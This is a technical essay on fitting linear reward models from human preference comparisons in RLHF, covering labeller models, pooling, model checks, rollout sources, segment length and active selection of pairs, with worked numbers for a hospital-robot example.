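These are small networks from 2022, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also mix two problems. A network can represent distance to the mouth, but the sampled trajectories didn't require it to. A linear reward whose only feature is the signed difference could not represent distance, and comparing trajectories from behind the head would only change its weight to another wrong value. If the reward included both features, such comparisons would distinguish the two.

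### Labellers who judge decisions

People may also judge how well the agent acted, regardless of the reward it collected. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends before the crash, and in another the driver escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would prefer the second.

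They propose that labellers compare regret, here meaning the reward lost within a clip through poor decisions. If the outcome of each action is predictable, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [w·Phi + V(end)],

where V(s) is the highest total reward that the agent could still collect from state s. The labeller prefers the first clip with probability sigmoid(regret of the second − regret of the first). Suppose every step costs 1 and the agent must reach a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that the labeller picks the first clip 98 percent of the time.

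To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The summed-reward model had an average held-out loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With about 180 or more preferences, both models led to near-optimal policies. With 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often.

The results also depended on how pairs were sampled. The researchers collected a second batch solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the model's policies did worse than random actions.

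The regret model is harder to fit because V depends on the best policy, which depends on w, so the negative log-likelihood may no longer be convex. Knox and colleagues approximate V using the average features of a fixed set of policies. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing complete runs with the same starting point, since the two models agree when those runs reach an end state and outcomes are predictable. But longer runs make the nonlinearity constant larger.

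A fit that assumes labellers judge summed reward can still be useful when they actually judge regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that the fit then approximates the advantage of each action, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. With a linear reward, this requires features that can express the advantage. Training on the exact advantage as the reward gives the right policy, because only the best actions avoid a loss. An approximation can fail if it gives slightly positive values to a loop of actions, because the agent can then collect reward by repeating the loop forever. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the policy training and taking the highest-valued action in each state.

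The designers could instead change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the same kind of delivery game:

- Showing people each clip's total reward or regret moved their answers towards the corresponding model and improved the learned rewards. In practice nobody could show these numbers, because they come from the true reward.
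- Teaching people to calculate either quantity also made their answers fit better, with ten people per group. Rewards learned from the regret group improved, but those from the summed-reward group got worse.
- Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect on how well the answers fitted regret.

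The researchers attribute the worse rewards to the fact that summed reward doesn't always determine the best policy. For example, a constant added to the reward at each step can cancel out when two clips are compared. Closer agreement with a preference model therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the training for summed reward carried over, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Even so, the regret model fit the preferences of untrained people better than the summed-reward model fit those of people trained to use it. The groups were small and everyone had been taught the true reward, but the results suggest that summed reward is an unnatural way for people to judge short clips.

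### Several labellers in one fit

Pooling can distort the weights even when the labellers agree on every trade-off. Suppose a careful labeller has weights (3, 6) on progress and clearance, and a careless one has (0.5, 1). Both consider a metre of clearance worth 20 metres of progress. Each answers half of the comparisons, and every pair has z = (1, 0) or z = (0, 1).

Together, the two labellers pick the run with more progress 79 percent of the time and the run with more clearance 86 percent of the time, which gives pooled weights of (1.31, 1.85). A metre of clearance is now worth only 14 metres of progress. If one route has 17 metres more progress and a metre less clearance than another, both labellers usually reject it, but the pooled reward ranks it higher. Multiplying a shared w by a separate consistency factor for each labeller would fix this example.

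Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove a stronger result for labellers with different reward weights. A linear Bradley–Terry fit can rank one option above another even though every labeller prefers the other. It can also contradict the majority even when some linear reward would agree with the majority on every pair. Both failures can occur even if every pair is compared equally often and each labeller ranks options by their own linear reward.

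Unanimity fails because the reward is restricted to be linear. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) restates the known result that a fit with a free score for each option ranks options by Borda count, the average share of votes each option wins against the others. Ge and colleagues note that this ranking always respects unanimity, though not always the majority. A reward that must be linear in the options' features can produce fewer rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) consider three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, like the robot's three speeds. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings of these options.

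Nasipuri and colleagues also report Hollender and Kraiczy's result that unanimity holds if the directions of the feature differences are evenly spread, although the fit can still contradict a majority preference. The method Nasipuri and colleagues propose penalises the linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it violates, and on a real dataset it produced 16 percent fewer violations than the ordinary fit. This may help when the aim is to respect votes, but it doesn't determine whose preferences should count when labellers want different things.

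*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats disagreement as error. It compares M labellers with an ideal one over K rounds, and assumes that each labeller's preference probabilities deviate from the ideal by at most ω in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its method of weighting the comparisons has regret of at most √(K/M) + ω, and no method can do better in the worst case. Treating every answer as if it came from the ideal labeller can lead to regret of ω√K, up to a limit of K.

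With 10,000 rounds, four labellers and ω = 20, these figures are 70 and 2,000. Adding labellers helps until there are about K/ω² of them, or 25 here, after which their errors dominate. But a fixed total is a strong assumption. A labeller who is always off by five percentage points reaches ω = 500 in 10,000 rounds. This total grows in proportion to K, so the guaranteed loss per round never shrinks to zero.

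### The case for keeping the linear model

A linear reward is easy to fit and inspect, and it often still ranks trajectories correctly when the sigmoid is the wrong curve. Suppose a labeller with weights (1, 2) answers at random a fifth of the time. With the same two kinds of pair, the fitted weights are (0.78, 1.42), so a metre of clearance is worth 18 metres of progress instead of 20. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the best-fitting weights are a positive multiple of the labeller's weights for any increasing curve.

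The careful and careless labellers are also an example of a wrong curve, since their average preference probability depends only on the reward gap at the weights (1, 2). If they compared pairs whose feature differences were normally distributed, the fit would recover the 20 metres. Feature differences between real rollouts won't be normally distributed, but using varied pairs reduces this kind of error.

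This defence doesn't apply to the speed example, where the utility is curved and no spread of pairs produces a linear reward that is highest at speed 1. It also doesn't apply to labellers who disagree about trade-offs, because no single w describes them all.

The remaining argument is that designers can improve the features. Adding x² fixed the speed example, and Tien and colleagues found that adding one feature, which recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch, greatly improved performance on a task that more data and larger networks had not solved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested linear rewards on features written by language models in three tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and driving on a highway. These rewards ranked trajectories more accurately than rewards written directly by a language model, even though the true rewards did not have to be linear.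 The labels came from formulas and language models, so the experiments don't show that the features capture what people care about.

A linear reward is a sensible starting point for the hospital robot if the designers keep looking for missing features, because more comparisons will not make up for them.

### Checking the model

**Held-out likelihood.** The designers can set aside some comparisons and calculate the average negative log-likelihood of the answers. Random guessing gives 0.69, but a lower score doesn't show that the model is right. In the delivery game, a score of 0.62 looked acceptable until the regret model scored 0.57. Comparing the linear model with a richer one, such as one with squares and products of the features, is therefore a better test.

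The held-out pairs also need to come from different rollouts than the training pairs. In the speed example, a fit to pairs of speeds 0 and 1 scores 0.58 on other pairs of those speeds, which is the best any model could do. On pairs of speeds 1 and 2, the same fit scores 1.04, much worse than guessing. Tien and colleagues had high held-out accuracy because their test and training trajectories came from the same process. Fitting the model to the early rounds and evaluating it on the latest one is a harder test.

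To check calibration, the designers can group held-out comparisons by the size of the predicted reward gap, w·z, and measure how often the labeller chose the predicted winner. As the gap grows, the predicted probability of that choice approaches 100 percent, but a labeller who answers at random a fifth of the time agrees with the prediction at most 90 percent of the time.

A fit can be well calibrated and still have the wrong utility. In the nine-to-one speed example, the fit correctly predicts that the labeller picks the faster run 68 percent of the time overall. Only splitting the comparisons by speed reveals that the true figures are 73 and 27 percent. The designers should therefore check calibration within ranges of each feature and for each labeller. Small errors in the curve are hard to detect. *Parametric Modal Regression with Error in Covariates* (2022) notes that tests of fit have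 little power to distinguish curves as similar as the sigmoid and the probit.

If a labeller usually prefers trajectory A to B and B to C, the linear model implies that they usually prefer A to C. If they usually prefer C to A instead, and this cycle persists when they repeat the comparisons, no model that gives each trajectory a single score can fit all three preferences, so adding features to Phi won't help. One answer per pair isn't enough to establish such a cycle, because cycles among similar trajectories often arise by chance.

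Pooling labellers' answers can also create cycles. If three consistent labellers rank the trajectories ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the designers should look for cycles within each labeller's answers. The absence of cycles is weak evidence for a linear reward, because the labeller in the speed example would never produce a lasting cycle.

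If the model is right, fitting it separately to comparisons from early and late rollouts should give the same weights apart from random error. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) describes a general version of this check, which is to reweight the data towards different values of an input and see whether the coefficients change. *maars* (2021), an R package, draws the corresponding graphs for ordinary linear regression.

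In the speed example, 20 early comparisons of speeds 0 and 1 and 20 late comparisons of speeds 1 and 2 would typically give weights near 1 and −1. The difference is 2.8 times its standard error, so even these 40 comparisons would probably expose the problem. The weights can also differ because the labeller's standards have changed or their answers have become noisier. Extra noise shortens w without changing the trade-offs, so the designers should compare the ratios of the weights as well as their sizes. Reweighting comparisons from a single round avoids confusing a wrong model with a change in the labeller, but that round must contain both slow and fast runs.

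## Where the rollouts come from

The designers can compare slow runs with fast ones only if some policy has produced both. They can roll out the current policy, reuse rollouts from earlier policies, let the robot explore before anyone labels anything, or train several policies on different candidate weights. Or they can use a fixed dataset, or invent feature vectors without running the robot. Each source gives different feature differences z, and so different information about w.

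### Spread and relevance

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of Phi across the rollouts from some source. For two rollouts drawn at random, the feature difference z has mean zero and covariance 2Σ. When the answers are uncertain enough that p(1 − p) is close to 0.25, n comparisons give an information matrix of about nΣ/2. If the features vary independently, the standard error of each weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its feature.

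Suppose that early in training the robot wanders, so that progress has a standard deviation of 10 metres across rollouts and clearance one of 0.5 metres. Later it settles into a good route, and the figures fall to 2 metres and 10 centimetres. With true weights of (1, 2) and normally distributed features, 100 comparisons give these standard errors:

| Source | Progress weight | Clearance weight |
|---|---|---|
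| Early, varied policy | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Settled policy | 0.73 | 1.47 |

The settled policy needs about nine times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. If it always acted the same way in a building that never changed, every z would be zero and the labeller would choose at random. More spread helps only up to a point. Doubling the early spread would barely reduce either standard error, because more of the answers would be nearly certain.

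If the linear preference model is right, early and late comparisons are evidence about the same weights, even if the robot no longer takes the early routes. The designers should still label later rollouts, because some features vary only once the robot is competent. For example, a feature for how gently the robot docks at the ward would be zero in every early z, because the early policies never reach the ward.

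Early rollouts can also mislead if the model is wrong. In the earlier speed example, a model fitted to comparisons of speeds 0 and 1 would reward a robot already driving at speeds between 1 and 2 for going faster, whereas a model fitted to comparisons of its current rollouts would correctly reward it for slowing down.

Current rollouts are the most relevant to the next update, but they become more similar as the policy converges. Old and exploratory rollouts cover more directions in feature space but may show behaviour that no longer occurs. Designers can measure coverage before paying a labeller, because the average of zz′ depends only on the features, not on the labels.

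### Exploring before the first label

A random first policy visits few states, and its behaviour is hard to judge. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore delays labelling for the first 10,000 steps. During those steps, the agent earns an artificial reward for novelty, which is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states it has already visited.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 simulated answers. Over ten runs, the robot learned faster and reached a higher final score with the exploration phase. Adding the exploration phase to their version of Christiano and colleagues' method helped on two of three locomotion tasks.

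*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a later benchmark, repeats the argument for exploration but doesn't test it, because every method in the main comparison explores first, including the agents trained on the true reward. It does test when to ask for labels. With the total number of comparisons fixed, neither doubling nor halving the number in the first session gave a big gain in most tasks. Shifting labels between early and late rollouts may therefore matter less than the argument about spread implies, at least for neural-network rewards and a simulated labeller that never errs.

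A novelty bonus based on states may not vary the features that a linear reward depends on. The robot could visit every storeroom in the hospital without passing a person, so clearance would never vary. Designers who already have a feature list could reward novelty in Phi instead. They would need a simulator or an empty building, since a hospital won't let an untrained robot pass close to patients to collect data.

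### Labelling near the current policy

Many agents train from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and designers can draw pairs for comparison from it. If half its rollouts come from an old policy and half from the current one, the feature covariance gains a term dd′/4, where d is the difference between the two policies' average features. The old rollouts therefore add information along the direction where behaviour has changed. But if the old policy is much worse, the labeller's choice between an old rollout and a new one is obvious and adds little information.

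*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that drawing segments from the whole store wastes labels. In its first example, an agent crosses a square to the opposite corner, learning from eight comparisons of five-step segments. Choosing pairs at random, or by disagreement between several reward models, often selected segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the pairs came only from recent segments.

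Their full method draws pairs from the last ten trajectories in most tasks. Averages over five runs were:

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | Recent trajectories | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running, 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing, 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
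| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The gains in the first two rows are substantial, but the door result is well within the variation between runs. The full method also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into shorter snippets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. In a separate test on three locomotion tasks, changing only the source of the pairs improved PEBBLE considerably. Taking 20 or 50 percent of the pairs from the whole store made the full method worse.

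Sampling can also be too recent. In the four-legged running task, storing the last 50 trajectories removed the benefit, but storing the last 5 instead of the last 10 did not reliably help. Hu and colleagues suggest that pairs from a very small store are too similar to be informative.

They also argue that if the fitted reward is wrong by ε on average over the states and actions that the current policy visits, the policy's estimated value is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), plus any error from estimating long-run value. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first term is 100ε. But this bound on the current policy's value doesn't cover the other actions that the agent has to compare with its usual ones to improve the policy.

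The case for using recent rollouts is strongest for neural networks, which can be accurate about current behaviour and badly wrong elsewhere. A linear reward uses the same weights everywhere, so I expect recent rollouts to help less when the features are good, though these experiments do not test that.

### Policies with different aims

The designers can also create spread deliberately by training policies on different candidate weights. A robot trained on (1, 0) drives straight down the busy corridor, and one trained on (0, 1) takes the long way round. A labeller comparing their rollouts judges the trade-off directly. But two such policies aren't enough to determine both weights if each policy's features are the same in every rollout, because every z then lies along one line. In general, m such policies cover at most m − 1 directions.

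Training a separate policy for every candidate weight vector takes a lot of computation. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) avoid this by training one policy that takes the weights as an input. Their simulated robot searches homes for objects and has five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. They then fit the weights to a user's comparisons and measure the cosine similarity between the fitted weights and weights chosen by experts, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

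With 50 comparisons of single trajectories, the similarity was only 0.36. Giving all five objectives equal weight would have scored at least 0.45, whatever the experts' weights were, because no weight can be negative. With 500 comparisons, the similarity rose to 0.90.

Hwang and colleagues did much better by having users compare two trajectories from one set of weights with two from another. After 25 such comparisons, the similarity was 0.94. Users had watched 100 trajectories, the same number as in 50 ordinary comparisons. Averaging two rollouts per group halves the variance due to chance without changing the average difference between the groups. The grouped version also uses a different fitting procedure, so grouping may not account for the whole improvement.

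For language models, *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) creates contrast without training extra policies. Half of the pairs contain two ordinary responses from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. In the theoretical version, the first of these multiplies each response's probability under the current policy by e^r, the second multiplies it by e^(−r), and both then rescale. The reward implied by training so far, r, is β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference.

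If the current policy produces two kinds of response equally often, with values of r that differ by 2, then two responses sampled from it are of different kinds half the time. When one response is sampled from each of the two modified policies instead, they are of different kinds 79 percent of the time.

Their analysis also shows that the ideal pair has very different features but similar total rewards, which keep the outcome of the comparison uncertain. The pair with the largest contrast therefore isn't always best. They prove that, if the reward model can represent the true reward, the theoretical version estimates the reward most accurately in the directions that most affect the policy's performance.

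Feng and colleagues tested a practical approximation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used another model to simulate the labeller. The scores below are the labeller's reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so higher is better.

| Source of each pair | Labels in large batches | Labels at every training step |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −13.7 | −7.1 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implied reward | −13.4 | −6.8 |
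| Current and reference policies | −12.8 | −9.0 |
| PILAF | −12.3 | −6.4 |

With large batches, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40 percent less training, and so fewer labels, though generating each pair took 50 percent more computation. This is useful evidence for mixing ordinary and contrasting rollouts, but it comes from one model and one simulated labeller. The experiments also trained the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward.

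### Learning without running the agent

A fixed dataset has only the variation its collectors gave it. The designers can choose pairs from it and use pessimism where coverage is poor, but they can't add missing feature directions. A dataset can include a wide range of good and bad behaviour and still lack some of these directions. Tien and colleagues' feeding data had that range, but the spoon nearly always approached from the front.

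At the other extreme, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use hypothetical trajectories in their method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). The language model that writes the features also estimates the smallest and largest total that each could reach in one run. A program then draws each total at random from its range and forms pairs that differ in at most two features. For the hospital robot, a labeller might have to choose between 40 metres of progress with one metre of clearance and 30 metres of progress with two metres of clearance.

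Because the program draws each feature independently, two features that always move together in real rollouts can vary separately. The labeller can also judge a dangerous policy's behaviour without anyone having to run it. But many of the feature combinations may be physically impossible, and if the linear model is wrong, these impossible combinations affect the best-fitting weights. In the speed example, imagined runs spread evenly between speeds 0 and 2 would give speed a weight of zero.

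The pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks each had two true rewards. The score is the rank correlation between the fitted and true rewards over 500 real trajectories, which is 1 when both rewards put the trajectories in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The alternative to fitting a reward was to have a language model write one directly, from either a realistic description of the aims or a very detailed one based on the true reward's code.

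| Task and true reward | EARS, 2,000 noisy comparisons | Prompting, realistic description | Prompting, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second reward | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Insulin, first reward | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, second reward | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, second reward | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

EARS scored 0.73 on the first pandemic reward, where prompting failed even with the detailed description. Prompting did better when the aim was easy to describe, such as maximising average traffic speed. The scores are averages over only three runs, and the standard error for prompting with the realistic description on the first insulin reward was 0.29.

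The simulated labels may inflate EARS's scores. The true rewards apply to real steps, so the researchers needed another function to compare imagined totals. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring, so information about the test could reach the weights through the labels.

A second experiment avoids this problem by having a language model label the pairs from the written description. With the realistic description, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the two insulin rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for prompting. But on the first traffic reward, which combines speed, safe gaps and smooth driving, EARS scored close to zero, below prompting's 0.27, and the detailed description raised its score only to 0.20.

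The researchers also compared EARS with two methods that learned from real rollouts. Both methods had an advantage, because their rollouts came from policies trained on the true reward. EARS needed far fewer comparisons than a network that took every step as input, and it usually matched or beat a network that took each trajectory's summed observations as input.

This doesn't show that imagined trajectories are as good as real ones, because the other methods used raw observations and neural networks, while EARS used designed features and a linear reward. The features clearly matter, since EARS's insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07 when it drew imagined values of the raw observations instead. A fairer test would fit the same linear reward to real rollouts, using the same designed features.

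The researchers did not train any policies on the fitted rewards, and no people labelled these pairs. People may find it hard to judge a list of totals, especially totals that no rollout could produce. A list of totals also leaves out anything that isn't a feature. If noise isn't a feature, for example, people can object to the hospital robot's noise only if they watch a video of it. I would use imagined comparisons to get rough starting weights, then have people watch real or simulated rollouts before trusting those weights.

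### Segment length

The designers also have to decide how much of each rollout to show. Take again a steady reward advantage of 0.05 per step, now all from a single feature with a weight of 1. The information about that weight is then p(1 − p)z²:

| Steps per segment | Chance of picking the better segment | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.0006 |
| 25 | 78% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.44 |
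| 100 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

Very short segments barely differ, and very long ones make the answer obvious. The best length here is about 50 steps if the number of comparisons is fixed. If total viewing time is fixed instead, shorter segments are better, since two 25-step comparisons give a total of 0.54. A larger advantage per step would make the best length shorter.

The experiments provide less guidance on segment length than this calculation does. Lee and colleagues found that longer segments worked better than single steps for four-legged walking, and suggested that longer segments provide more context. The later benchmark used 50-step segments for locomotion and 25-step segments for manipulation, but did not test which length was best.

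Labelled segments can be cut into snippets to get more data. Hu and colleagues took 20 snippets of 35 to 45 steps from each 50-step pair and gave them all the original label. If the reward gap builds up evenly over the steps, a 40-step snippet has only 80 percent of the gap that produced the label, so a linear fit to such snippets would make the weights 25 percent too large. The 20 snippets also share one label, so standard errors that treat them as independent would be far too small.

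### Matched starting states

Two responses to the same prompt have the same starting state, but two clips of a robot may not. If one clip starts in an empty lobby and the other in a crowded ward, most of the difference in clearance comes from the location. This extra variation is harmless and can even help if the linear model is right, but it is a problem if the locations also differ in something that the features leave out.

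In an earlier example, unrecorded noise shrank the fitted progress weight. If the noise comes from the building and not from the robot, starting both runs in the same corridor at the same time of day makes it equal in both, so it cancels. The designers then can't learn from the comparisons how much the labeller dislikes noisy corridors. That is harmless if the robot has no choice of corridor, but if it does, they need to compare routes through different corridors and add noise to the feature list.

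With a simulator, the designers can start two runs from the same state and show the labeller each one up to a natural stopping point, such as the next junction. If the clips are too short, the labeller may still judge what will happen after they end, even with a shared start. Comparing complete runs may make the answers nearly certain.

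## Choosing which pairs to label

A hundred rollouts of the hospital robot make 4,950 possible pairs, and the labeller may have time for fifty. The simplest rule is to choose pairs uniformly at random. Random pairs are easy to choose and represent the whole pool, so the designers can use them to check the preference model as well as to fit it. But many of the answers will repeat what the designers already know from earlier ones. Active learning instead scores the candidate pairs using what the designers know so far about w, and the labeller compares the highest-scoring pairs.

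### What one more comparison is worth

With a linear reward, the designers can estimate the value of a comparison before anyone answers it. Their uncertainty about the robot's two weights forms an ellipse around the estimate, and its area is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant of H. A new comparison with feature difference z adds p(1 − p)zz′ to H, which multiplies the determinant by

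1 + p(1 − p)z′H⁻¹z.

As before, z′H⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted reward gap, and p(1 − p) is small when the answer is predictable. At the weights fitted to the 30 comparisons, (0.99, 0.28), the values are:

| z | Chance of picking the first rollout | z′H⁻¹z | p(1 − p)z′H⁻¹z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| (1, −1) | 67% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| (0, 1) | 57% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | 78% | 0.91 | 0.15 |
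| (2, 2) | 93% | 3.63 | 0.24 |
| (3, 3) | 98% | 8.17 | 0.17 |
| (−0.6, 2) | 49% | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The labeller has already judged each of the first three kinds of pair ten times. Over all the comparisons in a fit, the values in the last column add up to the number of features, so another comparison from the same mix has an average value of 2/30, or 0.067. A comparison at (2, 2) has three or four times that value and shrinks the ellipse by 10 percent, compared with 3 percent for an average comparison from the mix.

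The designers know least about directions close to (1, 1), because no past comparison included a rollout that was better on both features. They would learn more from a contrast of (2, 2) than from (1, 1), but less from (3, 3), because the labeller's answer would be too predictable. The best contrast in this direction is about (1.9, 1.9), where the labeller would pick the better rollout 92 percent of the time.

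The last row offers two metres more clearance for six metres less progress. Although its contrast is smaller than that of (2, 2), it is nearly as informative because the fitted weights predict a near-tie. Feng and colleagues also favour such pairs in their analysis.

### Comparing the predictions of several candidate weights

The ellipse is a poor description of the uncertainty after only a dozen answers. The designers can instead keep a sample of plausible weight vectors, as the APReL library does, and look at what each one predicts. Write p̄ for the average of p over the sample. Three common rules use it or the spread around it:

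- **Ensemble disagreement** picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. The predictions can be votes for a winner or probabilities.
- **Volume removal**, which Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, picks the pair with the largest min(p̄, 1 − p̄).
- **Information gain** picks the pair with the largest h(p̄) − (the average of h(p)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an answer in bits.

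Volume removal keeps a distribution over plausible weights, and each answer removes some of the mass from weights that made that answer unlikely. The method chooses the pair that maximises the share of mass removed by whichever answer would remove less. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) defines this share as the average, over the current distribution, of 1 minus the probability of the answer.

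Suppose only two weight vectors remain plausible for the robot, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and they are equally likely:

| z | Chance of picking the first under each | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 52%, 48% | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.50 | 0.002 bits |
| (2, −2) | 88%, 12% | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
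| (1, 1) | 95%, 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Volume removal can't exceed 0.5, and two identical trajectories always reach that limit because every possible w gives p = 1/2. The answer to such a question is random and reveals nothing about w. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the identical pair is an optimal choice under this rule. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because optimisers tended to get stuck at other, more useful pairs. The flaw comes from scoring with the exact sigmoid. Bıyık and Sadigh approximate the answer probability with min(1, e^(w·z)) to speed up their sampling of weights, and a score based on that approximation would be zero for identical trajectories.

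Information gain is the designers' uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that would remain if they knew w. For identical trajectories both are one bit, so the gain is zero. The rule favours pairs where the designers can't predict the answer but the labeller, who knows what they want, can give it confidently. When the plausible weights are close together, the information gain in nats is about half of p(1 − p)z′H⁻¹z, so the two calculations usually agree on which pairs to label once there is enough data.

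Disagreement in votes, unlike disagreement in probabilities, scores the barely different pair as highly as the sharp trade-off. Volume removal has a similar weakness. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, explain that disagreement is the usual choice for neural-network rewards because sampling plausible networks takes a lot of computation. Their method tracks uncertainty in only a few directions of the network's parameters, which reduces the computation enough to make information gain practical. The designers don't face this problem because they have only a handful of linear weights.

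### The early experiments

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, using 100 random sets of true weights. Learning the weights was faster with information gain on every task. The simulated labeller also gave far fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, and slightly fewer than to random pairs.

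They then asked 15 people about two of the simulations and 12 people about a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The participants did not judge randomly chosen pairs, so the study shows that information gain beats volume removal but not that it beats random selection.

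The paper also gives a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, such as one for the labeller's time, the designers should stop when no pair's information gain exceeds its penalty. Answers reveal overlapping information, so a later question can't be worth more on average than the best one available now.

In the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) roughly estimate the weights from human demonstrations, then refine the estimate with comparisons. They prove that this order is more informative than the reverse. In two further studies with the Fetch arm, people preferred the combined method to the alternatives.

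### When random pairs miss a rare case

Random selection can fail badly when one important situation is rare. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* for a learner that picks situations at random and has a labeller compare two actions in each. For a language model, a situation is a prompt and an action is a response. The learner fits w by maximum likelihood under a norm bound, then takes the action with the highest fitted reward.

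Their example has N situations, two actions in each, and T labels, where T is much smaller than N. Writing the better action first:

- In N − 1 ordinary situations, z = (1, 0).
- In one unusual situation, z = (−1/2, √3/2).
- The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), with α = 2 ln(N − 1), so the better action leads by α/2 in every situation.

With this lead, the labeller picks the better action with probability 1 − 1/N. The sample therefore misses the unusual situation and contains no mistakes with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. If that happens, every comparison has z = (1, 0) and favours the first action, so the best fit of length α is (α, 0). In the unusual situation, these weights score the better action α/2 below the other, so the policy chooses the wrong one. With 1,000 situations and 100 labels, this happens 82 percent of the time and loses 6.9 units of reward.

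The result depends on measuring the loss in the worst situation. Averaged over all 1,000 situations, the loss is only 0.007. For any fixed N, random sampling eventually finds the unusual situation, so the loss isn't permanent. The theorem is that, for a given budget, there are problems where labeling random pairs misses something that a better choice of pairs would have caught.

Das and colleagues propose choosing the situation and pair with the largest z′H⁻¹z, after adding a ridge term to H. In their example, this rule selects the unusual situation within the first two questions. They also prove that, in general, the rule's loss in the worst situation is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms and the size of the norm bound, where d is the number of features and κ is the nonlinearity constant. But the rule leaves out the factor p(1 − p) for the new pair, so among the hospital robot's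 candidates it would choose (3, 3), whose answer is 98 percent predictable.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing pairs that raise the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of zz′, which measures the amount of data in the least-covered direction. For the robot's 30 comparisons, the sum has eigenvalue 30 along (1, −1) and 10 along (1, 1), so this rule also favors pairs along (1, 1). It also ignores predictability. For a neural network, the paper replaces z with the gradient of the reward difference.

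One experiment tested the rule on a simulated running robot, using a network with 84 parameters trained on 100 comparisons. Adding 50 random samples raised the share of preferences predicted correctly from 73 to 77 percent, while adding 50 samples selected by the rule raised it to 96 percent. The gain is striking, but this was a single small experiment.

### Tests on language models

Das and colleagues tested a batch version of their rule on GPT-2, which they trained to write positive film reviews. A reward model trained on 5 percent of the 5,000 available comparisons, chosen by the rule, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent. A policy trained with 10 percent chosen by the rule beat one trained with the random 40 percent in 60 percent of cases. The win rate was the same in a dialogue test, but Das and colleagues had deliberately built the pool for that test with many close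 pairs and few clear ones, which made selection matter more.

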